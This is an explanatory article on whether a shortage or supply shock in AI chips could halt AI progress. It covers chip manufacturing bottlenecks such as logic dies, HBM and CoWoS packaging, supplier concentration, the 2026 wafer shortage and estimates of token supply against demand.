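# The "Chipocalypse": Could a Shortage of AI Chips Halt AI Progress?

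## What "chipocalypse" means and what it claims

"Chipocalypse" is a name for a feared collapse in the supply of advanced AI chips, the specialized processors that run systems such as ChatGPT. People who fear it expect such a collapse to stop AI progress, or nearly stop it. The research group Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), counts computing power among the most important inputs to a new AI model. The worry arises because nearly all of the chips that provide this power come from one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and most of its factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

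A chip shortage could slow AI progress for years without stopping it. Writers on the subject often don't distinguish slowing from stopping, and much of the evidence they cite is only about slowing.

### A Halloween article

In writing about AI, the word appears in *No More GPUs*, a short article in The Batch, the weekly newsletter of the online-education company DeepLearning.AI. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common kind of AI chip.) The article was part of a Halloween special, *Happy Halloween! Neural Nets Awaken, Foundation Models Go Rogue*, which, judging by the newsletter's weekly schedule, went out on October 26, 2022. Other pieces in the issue covered fears that chatbots had become conscious and that coworkers were secretly bots. Each piece described a fear, gave some "horror stories" from the news, and closed with advice on facing it. The tone was half joking, but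 there was real concern about chips that month.

The writers said that Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI processors and that American companies design nearly all of them. The US government had just barred the sale of these processors to China, and the writers argued that China might respond by cutting off American access to Taiwan's factories. They said military action would be a human tragedy and would also "imperil progress in AI."

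Their horror stories had causes of very different sizes. The new American export rules covered both chips and chipmaking equipment, and bound foreign chipmakers that used American software or tools. Other causes included Covid lockdowns, a drought in Taiwan and floods in Malaysia. The writers contrasted these with efforts to build factories elsewhere. China had been pursuing a plan to dominate semiconductors since 2014. The United States had passed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, with tax incentives for domestic plants. Intel had broken ground on two plants in Ohio for $20 billion, TSMC was building in Arizona for $12 billion, and Samsung planned a $17 billion factory in Texas. The writers thought none of these efforts was sure to succeed, because making the finest circuits is so difficult and expensive.

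The Halloween article's conclusion was milder than the word "chipocalypse" suggests. If a chipocalypse came, researchers would have to get good at workarounds that run on older chips, such as small data (methods that learn from fewer examples), data-centric development (improving the training data instead of the model) and more efficient model designs. This advice assumed that AI research would continue. It also partly reflected what the newsletter already favored, since the company's founder, Andrew Ng, had long promoted data-centric methods. Two weeks earlier, in *The Fate of GPU Prices and What It Means for AI* (2022), Ng had asked how long chips would keep getting faster and cheaper, and had expected small data and better algorithms to keep the field moving. The Halloween article ended by saying that a chip shortage would be "the least scary thing about a great-power conflict."

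The worry predates the article. In July 2021, during the pandemic's chip shortage, the computer scientist Luis Ceze (2021) asked whether the lack of chips would hold back AI. *Chips at Risk*, published in The Batch in early 2022, warned that a sustained shortage of advanced chips could be "a significant barrier to progress." It also noted that the pandemic shortage had mostly hit chips built with older methods, the kind used in cars and medical devices. Carmakers' troubles in 2021 are therefore poor evidence of what happens when AI chips run out.

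During the scramble for Nvidia's H100 chip, The Algorithmic Bridge's *The GPU Shortage Has Forced AI Companies to Take a Break* made a bolder claim. It argued that AI progress was already slowing, listed the lack of H100s as the first of three hurdles, and suggested the break could last until 2024. Nothing like a halt followed. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chip designers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5 times a year.

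### Chipageddon, RAMageddon and other meanings

The word seems to be rare in discussions of AI, and a search for it mostly turns up other uses. In January 2018, The Verge ran "Chipocalypse now" above *Processor flaw exposes 20 years of devices to new attack*, its report on Meltdown and Spectre, two processor security flaws. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Chipmageddon* used a similar coinage for the same flaws. In September 2025, President Trump posted a parody of the film *Apocalypse Now* labeled "Chipocalypse Now," threatening to send troops and immigration agents to Chicago (AP, 2025).

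Two related words do refer to supply shortages. "Chipageddon" was a car-industry insider's term for the chip shortage that followed the Covid lockdowns, and BBC's *Why is there a chip shortage for computers and cars?* helped to spread it. Rajguru (2021), in *We are still hurtling toward Chippagedon*, explained it as a blend of "chip" and "Armageddon." "RAMageddon" is the 2026 name for a shortage of memory chips, whose prices had risen by as much as 80 to 90% within months, according to The Week's *RAMageddon is ravaging the tech industry*. In 2021 people asked whether the shortage would hurt AI, whereas the 2026 shortage is caused by AI data centers, because memory makers earn more by supplying them than by supplying laptops and phones.

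Both of those words describe shortages that happened. "Chipocalypse," in the AI sense, describes something that has not.

### AI chips, compute and H100-equivalents

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions that AI needs, many of them at once. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon designs a series called Trainium. "Compute" means both the computing power these chips provide and the amount of calculation a project uses. Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is a single multiplication or addition.

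The number of chips is a poor measure of compute because chips differ so much in speed. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's 2016 flagship, the P100, which sold for $5,700, with the 2022 H100, which sold for $34,000. The H100 cost six times as much and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so one H100 does the work of about a hundred P100s. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), and a P100 counts as about 0.01 H100e. The conversion is approximate because a chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes, and halving the precision roughly doubles the speed.

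Nvidia's share of the market depends on whether it is measured in chips or computing capacity. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Nvidia had sold about half of them but accounted for over 66% of the computing capacity in use. The average Nvidia chip therefore had nearly twice the computing capacity of the average chip from the other designers.

AI companies spend their compute in three ways:

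- Training is the long calculation that produces a model, in which thousands of chips work together for weeks or months.
- Experiments are the smaller runs in which researchers try out new methods before risking a large training run on them.
- Serving users, which the field calls inference, means running the finished model each time someone asks it something.

A company short of chips can move them from one use to another, within limits. It can raise prices or cap usage to free chips for training, or postpone a training run to keep serving customers. Users may feel a shortage well before researchers do, or researchers may feel it first. So long waits and rising prices for an AI service are weak evidence that its developer has stopped improving its models.

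Chips also last, so the number in use can keep growing even when output falls. The compute stock is all the AI chips in use, and the flow is the new chips that arrive each year. Suppose the stock were 10 million H100e and factories delivered another 10 million a year. If deliveries fell by half, the stock would still grow by 50% in the following year, as long as few old chips went out of use. Researchers mostly work with the stock, while headlines about falling chip output describe the flow.

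### Shortage and supply shock

A shortage here means that supply grows more slowly than demand. Fortune (2026) described how this happens. Building a chip factory takes years and can cost tens of billions of dollars, and manufacturers hesitate to invest because demand could crash before the factory pays for itself. The shortage raises prices and shifts production toward AI chips, which bring in more money than other chips made on the same lines. AI buyers are therefore better placed in a general chip shortage than makers of cheaper goods, whose orders may be delayed.

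A supply shock is a sudden fall in output, whether from a war, a disaster, an embargo or a missing material. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, recently warned that Chinese missiles could cause one without any invasion by destroying the chip factories in Taiwan that AI depends on. He also argues that if only the United States had an AI good enough to give it an unassailable military advantage, China's best move might be to take TSMC out of action. On this view, AI progress would make a supply shock more likely.

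In a shortage, by definition, chip supply still grows. Buyers get fewer chips than they want but more than they had the year before. A shortage alone can therefore slow the growth of compute, even greatly, but cannot stop it.

*AI and Compute*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, contains an early example of that kind of limit. It extended the steep early trend in the compute used to train the largest models. A model on that trend that began training at the end of 2022 would have needed every GPU in every data center for three years. No company could have kept up with that trend, yet AI models improved quickly in the years that followed, so the limit on the growth of training runs did not stop AI progress.

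### What would count as a halt

"Progress" can mean at least three things in this debate, and a lack of chips would affect each of them differently.

People sometimes use "AI progress" to mean growth in compute, such as more chips, larger data centers and bigger training runs. This is the easiest kind to measure and the most directly tied to chip output. Others mean growth in what the best models can do, such as how long a software task they can finish without help. That depends on compute but also on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same ability with less compute. Still others mean wider use by people and companies, which depends heavily on price. Fortune reported a warning from the consultancy Gartner that even a 90% fall in the cost of running models would not make AI cheaper for businesses, partly because newer systems that act as agents process far more text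 per task. AI could therefore stay expensive for businesses while the best models kept improving.

The fear of a chipocalypse concerns the capabilities of the best AI models. A slowdown means that they keep improving at a lower rate, while a halt means that they stop improving, or improve too little to notice, for years. Existing models would remain usable in either case, because a trained model is a file that its owner can copy and run on the remaining chips.

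For a supply collapse to produce a halt, four claims must all hold:

1. Chip output falls. Factories deliver fewer AI chips than before, as opposed to fewer than buyers would like.
2. The compute stock stops growing. Deliveries sink so low that they do no more than replace the chips that fail or go out of service.
3. Nothing substitutes for the missing growth. Better methods, fuller use of existing chips and chips from older or rival factories together fail to make up for it.
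4. Capabilities stop improving. With compute flat and no substitute for its growth, the best models stay about where they are.

A slowdown in AI progress requires much less than a halt. Progress would slow even without a fall in chip output if compute grew more slowly than before and substitutes made up only part of the difference.

*The Batch* described the fear but suggested that better methods could substitute for scarce compute, and later shortages give that view some support. During the GPU shortage of 2023, Albergotti (2023) reported that researchers were finding ways to shrink AI models and argued that bottlenecks can help. *The Week*, citing *Nature*, reported that the memory shortage was similarly pushing researchers toward algorithms and hardware that need less memory, though it was also hurting laboratories that already struggled to get computing power. Both reports describe mild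 scarcity, and neither measures how much compute these efforts replaced. There is also reason to doubt that substitution would work as well in a severe collapse, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which use compute.

The four claims are also connected. A drought that cuts output for a few months may make only the claim about falling deliveries true. A war over Taiwan could affect all four at once, because the conflict that shut the factories might also scare off investors and break up the international cooperation that the workarounds rely on. How long a disruption lasts matters as much as how severe it is. If factories lose a month of production and then recover, the compute stock ends the year slightly smaller than planned, but an outage of several years would leave researchers with an aging stock and whatever factories elsewhere could supply.

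## How an AI chip is made and which step limits output

The drop in chip output that sets off a chipocalypse could start at any of several factories in different countries. Nvidia's B200 is an example of how these factories depend on one another. It belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The market researcher TrendForce expected Blackwell to make up over 70% of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments in 2026, and the newer Rubin 22%, according to I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments*.

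A B200 package contains two logic dies, which do the calculating, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the data. All ten sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that connects them. Different companies make the dies and the memory, and a separate production line joins them.

### From design to data center

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factories. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a keynote that the Blackwell architecture and the network of companies that build it took three years of work. The transcript, *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* (2025), includes the narration of a film that traces a Blackwell chip from blank silicon to finished server.

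TSMC makes the logic dies on a wafer, a silicon disk 12 inches across. Hundreds of steps build up the circuits one layer at a time. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, in which a machine reflects very short-wavelength light off a patterned mask and onto the wafer. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of these machines, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026).

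One exposure can cover only a little over 800 square millimeters. Nvidia fills nearly all of that area with a single die, and it puts two dies in each chip because it cannot print a bigger one. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of this size. Many of them fail, since a large die is more likely than a small one to contain a defect. In estimating what a B200 costs to make, Epoch AI assumed that 40% to 70% of the dies work, most likely 60%. At 60%, a wafer yields about 36 good dies, enough for 18 chips.

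Manufacturing a chip takes from 12 weeks to more than six months, according to the electronics trade association ECIA, and final assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks. Wafers with more complex circuits spend longer in the factory. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for logic chips this advanced, mostly in Taiwan. However, its Phoenix site has produced the first American-made Blackwell wafer, according to Nvidia's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence*.

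Three companies make the HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. HBM is a stack of DRAM dies, the same basic memory that ordinary computers use, with copper connections running vertically through them. In the process Hsu (2025) describes, the manufacturer etches narrow holes into the silicon, fills them with copper, and adds wiring and tiny solder bumps. It then fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds the back until the silicon is very thin. After adding bumps to the back, it removes the carrier, stacks the dies and molds a protective material around them.

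Samsung and Micron bond the layers one at a time, pressing each onto a film at more than 300°C. SK Hynix melts the solder at a lower temperature and fills the gaps with a molding compound, which is faster and puts less stress on the dies. Taller stacks are harder to make with either method. TrendForce (2025) describes faults in the vertical connections as a critical bottleneck once stacks reach 12 or 16 layers.

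According to TrendForce figures in I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*, HBM also takes more than two quarters to make, from the start of a wafer to final packaging. That is one and a half to two months longer than DDR5, the standard memory in servers and PCs. An HBM die is 35% to 45% larger than a DDR5 die of the same capacity, and the share of dies that work is 20% to 30% lower. An HBM wafer therefore holds roughly half as much usable memory as a DDR5 wafer.

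Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places them side by side on the interposer. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). One interposer wafer carries 32 Blackwell dies and 128 HBM stacks, enough for 16 chips. SPIL and Amkor, two packaging specialists, also do some of this work for Nvidia. The testing company KYEC then runs each chip for several hours in an oven at 125°C. Epoch AI estimates that a finished die spends one to four weeks in testing and cutting, then about eight more in packaging, final assembly and tests.

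Many more companies can build the servers. At Foxconn, robots place over 10,000 components on each Blackwell circuit board. Foxconn, Wistron, Quanta, Dell and others put the boards into racks. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, contains 1.2 million components and weighs 1,800 kilograms. Installation is quicker than chipmaking and is getting quicker still. A computing tray for the new Rubin chips takes two hours to install, down from two days for its predecessor, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*.

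These times mean that a Blackwell chip shipped at the end of December began as a blank wafer in July or earlier, and work on its memory probably began in the spring. Factories therefore can't make up a shortfall within weeks. A disruption would also take time to affect shipments. If TSMC stopped starting new wafers, finished chips would keep arriving for about five months as the wafers already in progress were completed. If packaging stopped, shipments would stop within about two months, even if many dies and memory stacks were waiting.

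Nvidia's inventory would add a little time. In January 2026 it held $8.8 billion of finished products, valued at production cost. If about three-quarters of that was GPUs, as Epoch AI assumes, the stock equaled roughly six weeks of Nvidia's spending on chip components. But some of the stock was older H200 chips that Nvidia was waiting for permission to sell to China.

### Why one input cannot replace another

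An AI chip needs logic dies to do the calculating, memory to supply them with data, and space on an interposer wafer for both, so extra supply of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

Chip factories can't easily switch products. A memory plant lacks the equipment and know-how to make leading-edge logic. Even a plant that makes ordinary DRAM needs extra tools to make the vertical connections in HBM. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, identifies those tools as the main obstacle to converting DRAM capacity to HBM.

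The number of B200s that packaging lines can start is therefore the smallest of three numbers:

chips started = min(good logic dies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 8, packaging slots)

The input that allows the fewest chips is the binding constraint, and adding more of the other two does not raise output. Some packages then fail their tests, so the number of finished chips is the number started multiplied by the packaging yield, the share that work. The dies and memory in a failed package cannot be recovered.

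Estimates of world supply in 2025 from Epoch AI make it possible to try this rule on real quantities. Suppose that chipmakers had used all of that supply to make B200s:

- Logic: factories produced about 2.4 million wafers of the 5-nanometer class, the family of processes that the B200 uses. At 36 good dies per wafer, that is 86 million dies.
- HBM: the market was worth about $31.6 billion, after an adjustment for the time between buying memory and selling a chip. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM, or 24 per stack. At about $15 per gigabyte, a stack costs $360, so the market amounted to 88 million stacks.
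- Packaging: TSMC had capacity for about 600,000 interposer wafers. At 16 chips per wafer, that is 9.6 million slots.

| Input | World supply in 2025 | Needed per B200 | B200s this allows | B200s started after a 10% loss of this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 86 million | 2 | 43 million | 9.6 million (no change) |
| HBM stacks | 88 million | 8 | 11 million | 9.6 million (no change) |
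| Packaging slots | 9.6 million | 1 | 9.6 million | 8.6 million (10% fewer) |

Packaging limits output in this example, so any loss of packaging capacity cuts output by the same percentage. HBM has a small margin: a 10% loss would leave enough memory for 9.9 million chips, just above the packaging limit, but a 20% loss would cut output by about 9%. Logic capacity could fall by more than three-quarters before it limited output.

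Packaging yield affects output whichever input is scarce. Epoch AI used a range of 65% to 95% for the B200. At 80%, the 9.6 million packages become 7.7 million working chips. If the yield fell to 72%, output would drop by 10%, even if the supply of dies, memory and packaging capacity stayed the same.

Changing the chip's design can change which input limits output. Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip, carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, 50% more than the B200. At the same price per gigabyte, the 2025 memory supply would have been enough for only 7.3 million B300s, fewer than the packaging lines could handle, so HBM would have limited output. A 10% loss of HBM would have cut output to 6.6 million chips, while a 10% loss of packaging capacity would have made no difference.

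Any one chip design uses its inputs in fixed proportions, but designers can change those proportions somewhat between generations. If memory is scarce, they can put less of it on each chip, though this slows the work that needs memory most. The change takes time because the new chip has to be tested and its maker has to find customers for it.

### How much of each input AI chips used in 2025

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value. They used only about 12% of advanced logic production (wafers made with 3- to 5-nanometer processes), which they shared with makers of phones and computers. Epoch concluded that packaging and memory had been the main bottlenecks.

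To estimate how many dies and how much memory and interposer space the designers used, the researchers first estimated how many of each chip had been sold, mostly from company revenue. They added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold, then multiplied the totals by what each chip needs, allowing for parts that fail.

They estimated total supply differently for each input. For logic, they divided TSMC's revenue by its estimated wafer prices and scaled the result up to cover other manufacturers. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so they drew a straight line between analysts' year-end figures. For HBM, they used Micron's public estimates of the market's size, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. They also adjusted for the delay between production and sale, because a chip sold in June was packaged in about April. They ran the calculation many times, varying prices,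 yields and delays within plausible ranges, and reported the median with a 90% confidence interval.

Several of these inputs are educated guesses because companies don't disclose how many of each chip they make, what share of dies work or exactly what they hold in inventory. The researchers did not count stocks held for Google and Amazon, so they probably understated those companies' use. A fuller version of the model, used for the May 2026 explorer, gives about 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic. The gap between the two versions gives a rough idea of how precise the figures are.

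The results agree with outside estimates. JP Morgan put Nvidia's 2024 use of CoWoS at 192,000 wafers, against 187,000 in Epoch AI's model. TrendForce put Nvidia's 2025 share of HBM at 68%, against 69% in the model. This is somewhat reassuring, although industry analysts may be working from many of the same reports.

The behavior of buyers and sellers is better evidence of scarcity than the share of an input that AI companies buy. HBM and CoWoS have few uses outside AI, so AI companies would buy nearly all of both even in a glut. All three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines to equip them, according to Epoch AI.

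The quarterly figures also show the bottleneck moving from CoWoS to HBM. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity, and the designers' share stayed between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, partly because Blackwell chips needed more memory. Another reason was that Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before American export controls took effect at the end of 2024, and the controls then removed most of their demand. Epoch AI cautions that the remaining share each quarter is a poor measure of spare capacity, because it includes use by other chip designers and errors in the model. Annual figures are more reliable.

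The 88% of logic capacity that the four AI designers didn't use went to processors for phones, PCs and network equipment. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometer wafers than all four combined. The AI companies had room to outbid other customers, so Epoch AI calls logic a "softer constraint." Doubling their share of logic from 12% to 24% would have meant taking about one in seven of the other customers' wafers, while doubling their use of HBM or CoWoS would have meant waiting for new capacity.

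The four designers could also have afforded the wafers. *Artificial Intelligence* (Piyush Akimitsu, 2026) uses the standard result that a small rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Logic made up about 13% of what the designers spent on chip components in 2025, or $7 billion of $52 billion. If TSMC had doubled its wafer prices and the designers had bought the same quantities, their component costs would have risen by only about 13%.

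The spare logic in the B200 example depends on this ability to outbid others. Chip designers order roughly as many dies as they expect to package. If TSMC lost 10% of its wafers in a factory accident and cut every customer's order by 10%, AI companies would lose dies they needed, and their chip output would fall. Output would hold steady only if TSMC let them take wafers from phone and PC makers, or if they had spare dies in stock.

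The component data in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components Documentation* end with 2025. A newer SemiAnalysis estimate, which covers only 3-nanometer wafers, puts AI chips' share at just under 60% in 2026 and a projected 86% in 2027, as the tightest constraint has moved to logic wafers and memory, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. The 60% is not directly comparable with the 12% for 2025, which also counted 5-nanometer wafers, but AI companies clearly have much less wafer capacity left to take from other buyers.

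### Concentration, shocks and shortages

Akimitsu measures how concentrated supply is at each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which antitrust authorities use. The index is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. American agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800.

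| Step | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | 74% for the top three firms | 2,030 |
| HBM | About 57% for the top firm | 4,174 |
| CoWoS packaging | 90% for TSMC | 8,100 |
| EUV machines | 100% for ASML | About 10,000 |

Akimitsu gives no concentration index for leading-edge logic, but reports that 92% of its production is in Taiwan. TSMC's share of about 90% would alone give a score of 8,100, compared with 1,410 for the cloud companies that rent out AI chips.

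A supply shock does more damage when production is concentrated in a few companies. If an accident shuts down half the lines of a company with 90% of the market, the world loses 45% of its supply. The same accident at one of ten equal companies removes only 5%. Under the minimum rule, the larger loss reduces AI chip output by the same share if that input already limits production, and can make it the limiting input if it wasn't before. Akimitsu cites a 2016 study by Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found that natural disasters at suppliers cause the heaviest losses to customers when the input is specialized and hard to replace.

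TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, SemiWiki reported. Akimitsu argues that the danger with small but essential inputs is losing them altogether, since even a steep price rise would add little to the cost of a chip.

The concentration index is a poor guide to which input will run short next. Shortages depend on whether capacity keeps up with demand, and one company can supply a whole market if it has built enough. TSMC dominated CoWoS packaging throughout 2025. Capacity was nearly exhausted at the start of the year, but the pressure eased after TSMC expanded from about 39,000 wafers a month to about 66,000. By the end of the year, HBM was in tighter supply than CoWoS, even though it had three suppliers and about half the concentration score.

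Concentration can still contribute to a shortage over time. A chain of monopolies, each adding its own markup, tends to produce less than a single company that owned every step. A dominant supplier may also be cautious about expanding, because its customers have nowhere else to buy. But the shortages of 2024 and 2025 began when demand for AI chips jumped, and the same few suppliers were already in place before then.

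The index also omits where suppliers are located and how soon their loss would be felt, both of which matter in a shock. Two of the three HBM suppliers are South Korean, so a crisis there could affect both at once. Packaging lines need HBM every day and stop without it. EUV machines last for years, so if ASML stopped shipping new ones, TSMC could keep printing wafers with those it has, as long as it could still get parts and repairs. A halt in ASML's deliveries would at first limit only the growth of chip output, even though ASML has the highest score in the table.

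## The chip shortage of 2026

Buyers ran short of chips in 2026 even though output rose. TSMC processed about 4.3 million wafers in the first quarter, 30% more than a year earlier, according to All About Industries. That count includes older manufacturing processes as well as the advanced ones used for AI chips, so it is only a rough guide to the supply of AI chips, but it is enough to show that 2026 brought a shortage rather than a supply shock.

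The shortage had not eased by December. At the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona factory on December 4, Wei joked to customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you." A few minutes later, Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, asked for more wafers on the same stage, according to Mint's *No more wafers*.

### Why factories lag behind orders

The wafers TSMC sold in 2026 came mostly from factories it had decided to build years earlier. Ben Thompson pointed out in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that TSMC raised its capital spending sharply in 2021 and then held it roughly flat, with small declines in 2023 and 2024. The big cloud companies began spending heavily on data centers soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not rise until 2025, when it grew 37% to $41 billion.

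In January 2026 TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year. By July it had raised the budget to at least $60 billion, Fortune (2026) reported, while worries about an AI bubble were unsettling financial markets. Wei had told investors in January that the year's spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027.

TSMC had good reason to be slow. *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that each factory on the campus would cost at least $20 billion. Spread over five years, that is at least $4 billion a year, whether or not the factory has orders to fill. Many businesses can buy less material or employ fewer people when sales fall, but a contract chipmaker can't cut its costs much, because nearly all of them are for buildings and machines. When an analyst asked in January whether the demand for AI was real,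 Wei answered, "I'm also very nervous about it," and said that careless investment would be a disaster for TSMC.

Demand could also fall for reasons unrelated to chips. In October 2026, amid public calls for American AI labs to slow down, the market analyst Zavier Wong said that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the labs did so or if funding became more expensive, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

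Thompson accepts that TSMC's caution is rational, but argues that it moves the risk onto TSMC's customers. TSMC has to pay for empty factories if it builds too many, but if it builds too few, the cloud companies lose the revenue that the missing chips would have earned. Thompson therefore thinks that asking TSMC to build more is useless, and that only the fear of losing business to a rival would change its behavior.

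This explanation fits 2026 better than 2025. Packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks in 2025, so a lack of wafer factories can't have been the main constraint on AI that year. TSMC was partly responsible for packaging but not for memory. By 2026 AI chips were taking more than half of the 3-nanometer wafers, and TSMC's earlier caution mattered much more. It is also easy to blame TSMC in hindsight, because a large expansion in 2023 would have been a bet on a product that was a few months old.

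Rivals can't fill the gap soon. Most of Samsung's factories make memory, and the company held back on expanding the rest, while Intel postponed much of its own expansion, according to Rißka's *TSMC, Samsung und Intel*. Even a customer willing to switch needs years to get a chip working on another company's process, Thompson notes. Elon Musk aims to reach volume production at his planned Terafab factory in the second half of 2028 but has admitted that the schedule is very uncertain, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

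Spending more does not speed up expansion either, because the companies that equip chip factories are also short of capacity. TSMC plans its factories several years ahead with its customers and their customers, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC boosts US investment by US$100B*, but it still badly underestimated the equipment it would need in 2026. In September 2026 Cliff Hou, a senior vice president at TSMC, said that the company's estimate had grown to 1.9 times the original figure between the end of 2025 and July. TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction, compared with four or five at a time in the past, and Hou said that even this was not enough, according to UDN's *SEMICON／侯永清：AI需求劇增30年首見 台積電所需採購設備超預期* (2026).

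Some key machines now take between ten months and two years to arrive, according to UDN's *布局美國 台積電拚擴產效率5大挑戰*. A machine that TSMC ordered when it revised its estimate in July 2026 would therefore arrive between May 2027 and July 2028. Wei told reporters in June that equipment makers blame their own suppliers for a lack of components, according to Wang (2026), *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*. Hou said the biggest obstacle was a severe shortage of construction workers in Taiwan and the United States, according to SBS's *TSMC "AI 수요 폭발로 전세계 20개 팹 건설…그래도 부족* (2026).

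In the meantime, TSMC is getting more out of its existing factories. Wei said on the October earnings call that the company was converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer work and shifting capacity between processes (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*, in Chinese). TSMC usually stops adding to a process once capacity reaches the target, but it is still adding 3-nanometer capacity, with a new factory in Taiwan due to start volume production in the first half of 2027 and one in Arizona due in the third quarter.

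### Signs of scarcity at AI companies

Executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all told investors in late 2025 that they could use or sell more computing power than they had. Google's finance chief expected supply to stay tight through 2026. Thompson, who collected these statements, concludes that the companies had already lost revenue because they lacked chips. The statements alone are weak evidence, because investors were worried about overspending on data centers, and executives could calm them by saying that they find customers for every new server immediately.

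Actions that hurt a company's own business are better evidence. Anthropic reduced its customers' usage quotas during peak hours and gave them incentives to work at other times, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). A company may also set quotas because heavy users on a flat monthly fee can cost more to serve than they pay. But that would be true at any hour, so limits that apply only at peak hours suggest that the company was running out of chips to serve customers.

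Customers are also booking further ahead, with all the capacity of TSMC's new Arizona plants taken until the end of 2027, according to All About Industries. This is stronger evidence of a shortage than a long waiting list, which can include buyers who order more than they need in the hope of getting a share.

### Epoch AI's estimate of token supply and demand

In May 2026 Epoch AI tried to measure the gap between supply and demand directly. The researchers estimated how many tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce each second. They concluded that this capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens seemed to be growing about 10-fold.

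To estimate supply, they imagined that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips were running one model. At the end of 2025 there were 3.4 million of these GPUs, with roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. They chose Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, because its design is public.

Answering a request has two stages. The chips first read the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of calculation. They then write the answer one token at a time, and for every token they must load the model from high-bandwidth memory again, so the speed of the memory matters most. While the memory is busy with one group of users, the calculating parts can start on the prompts of the next. The time for a group is then whichever takes longer, the calculating or the moving of data. For a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs serving B users, each with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token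 answer, Epoch AI calculated:

time in milliseconds = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

Loading the model takes up almost all of the 869 milliseconds, and it takes the same time for one user as for hundreds. With 100 users, a group takes 919 milliseconds and the rack generates about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, a group takes 1.3 seconds and the rack generates about 667,000 tokens a second. Beyond 869 users, calculation takes longer than loading, so adding users no longer increases the rack's output.

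Real racks are slower than this. The researchers compared their formulas with 111 measured runs of a closely related model and found that the chips reached about 65% of their advertised calculating speed and 30% of their memory speed. With this correction and a common method of speeding up the writing stage, a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second. The world's 48,000 racks of both types could write 20 billion tokens a second in response to 8,000-token prompts. For 25,000-token prompts, typical of AI agents that write software, the figure is 6 billion, and for 128,000-token prompts it is 500 million.

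The growth rate of 3.4x a year comes from the trend in the total computing speed of installed chips. Memory speed is growing faster, at 4.1x a year, so the researchers expect computing speed to limit growth in the long run.

Demand is much harder to measure, so the researchers used several proxies. The number of tokens that Google processes had grown about tenfold in a year, as had an outside estimate of the total for all providers. The researchers also estimated that if the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily all used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple reportedly do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

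At the end of 2025, the newest Nvidia chips alone could have served all the tokens that providers were processing, as long as prompts were short or of medium length. The shortage is a projection from the growth rates of demand and supply. If demand grows 10 times a year and supply grows 3.4 times, the ratio of demand to supply rises by a factor of about 2.9 a year. If engineers' demand was at the top of the estimated range, 4 billion tokens, it would exceed the 6 billion available for medium-length prompts in less than five months. If it was at the bottom, 200 million, that would take more than three years. For the longest prompts, the high estimate of engineers' demand was already eight times what the chips could supply.

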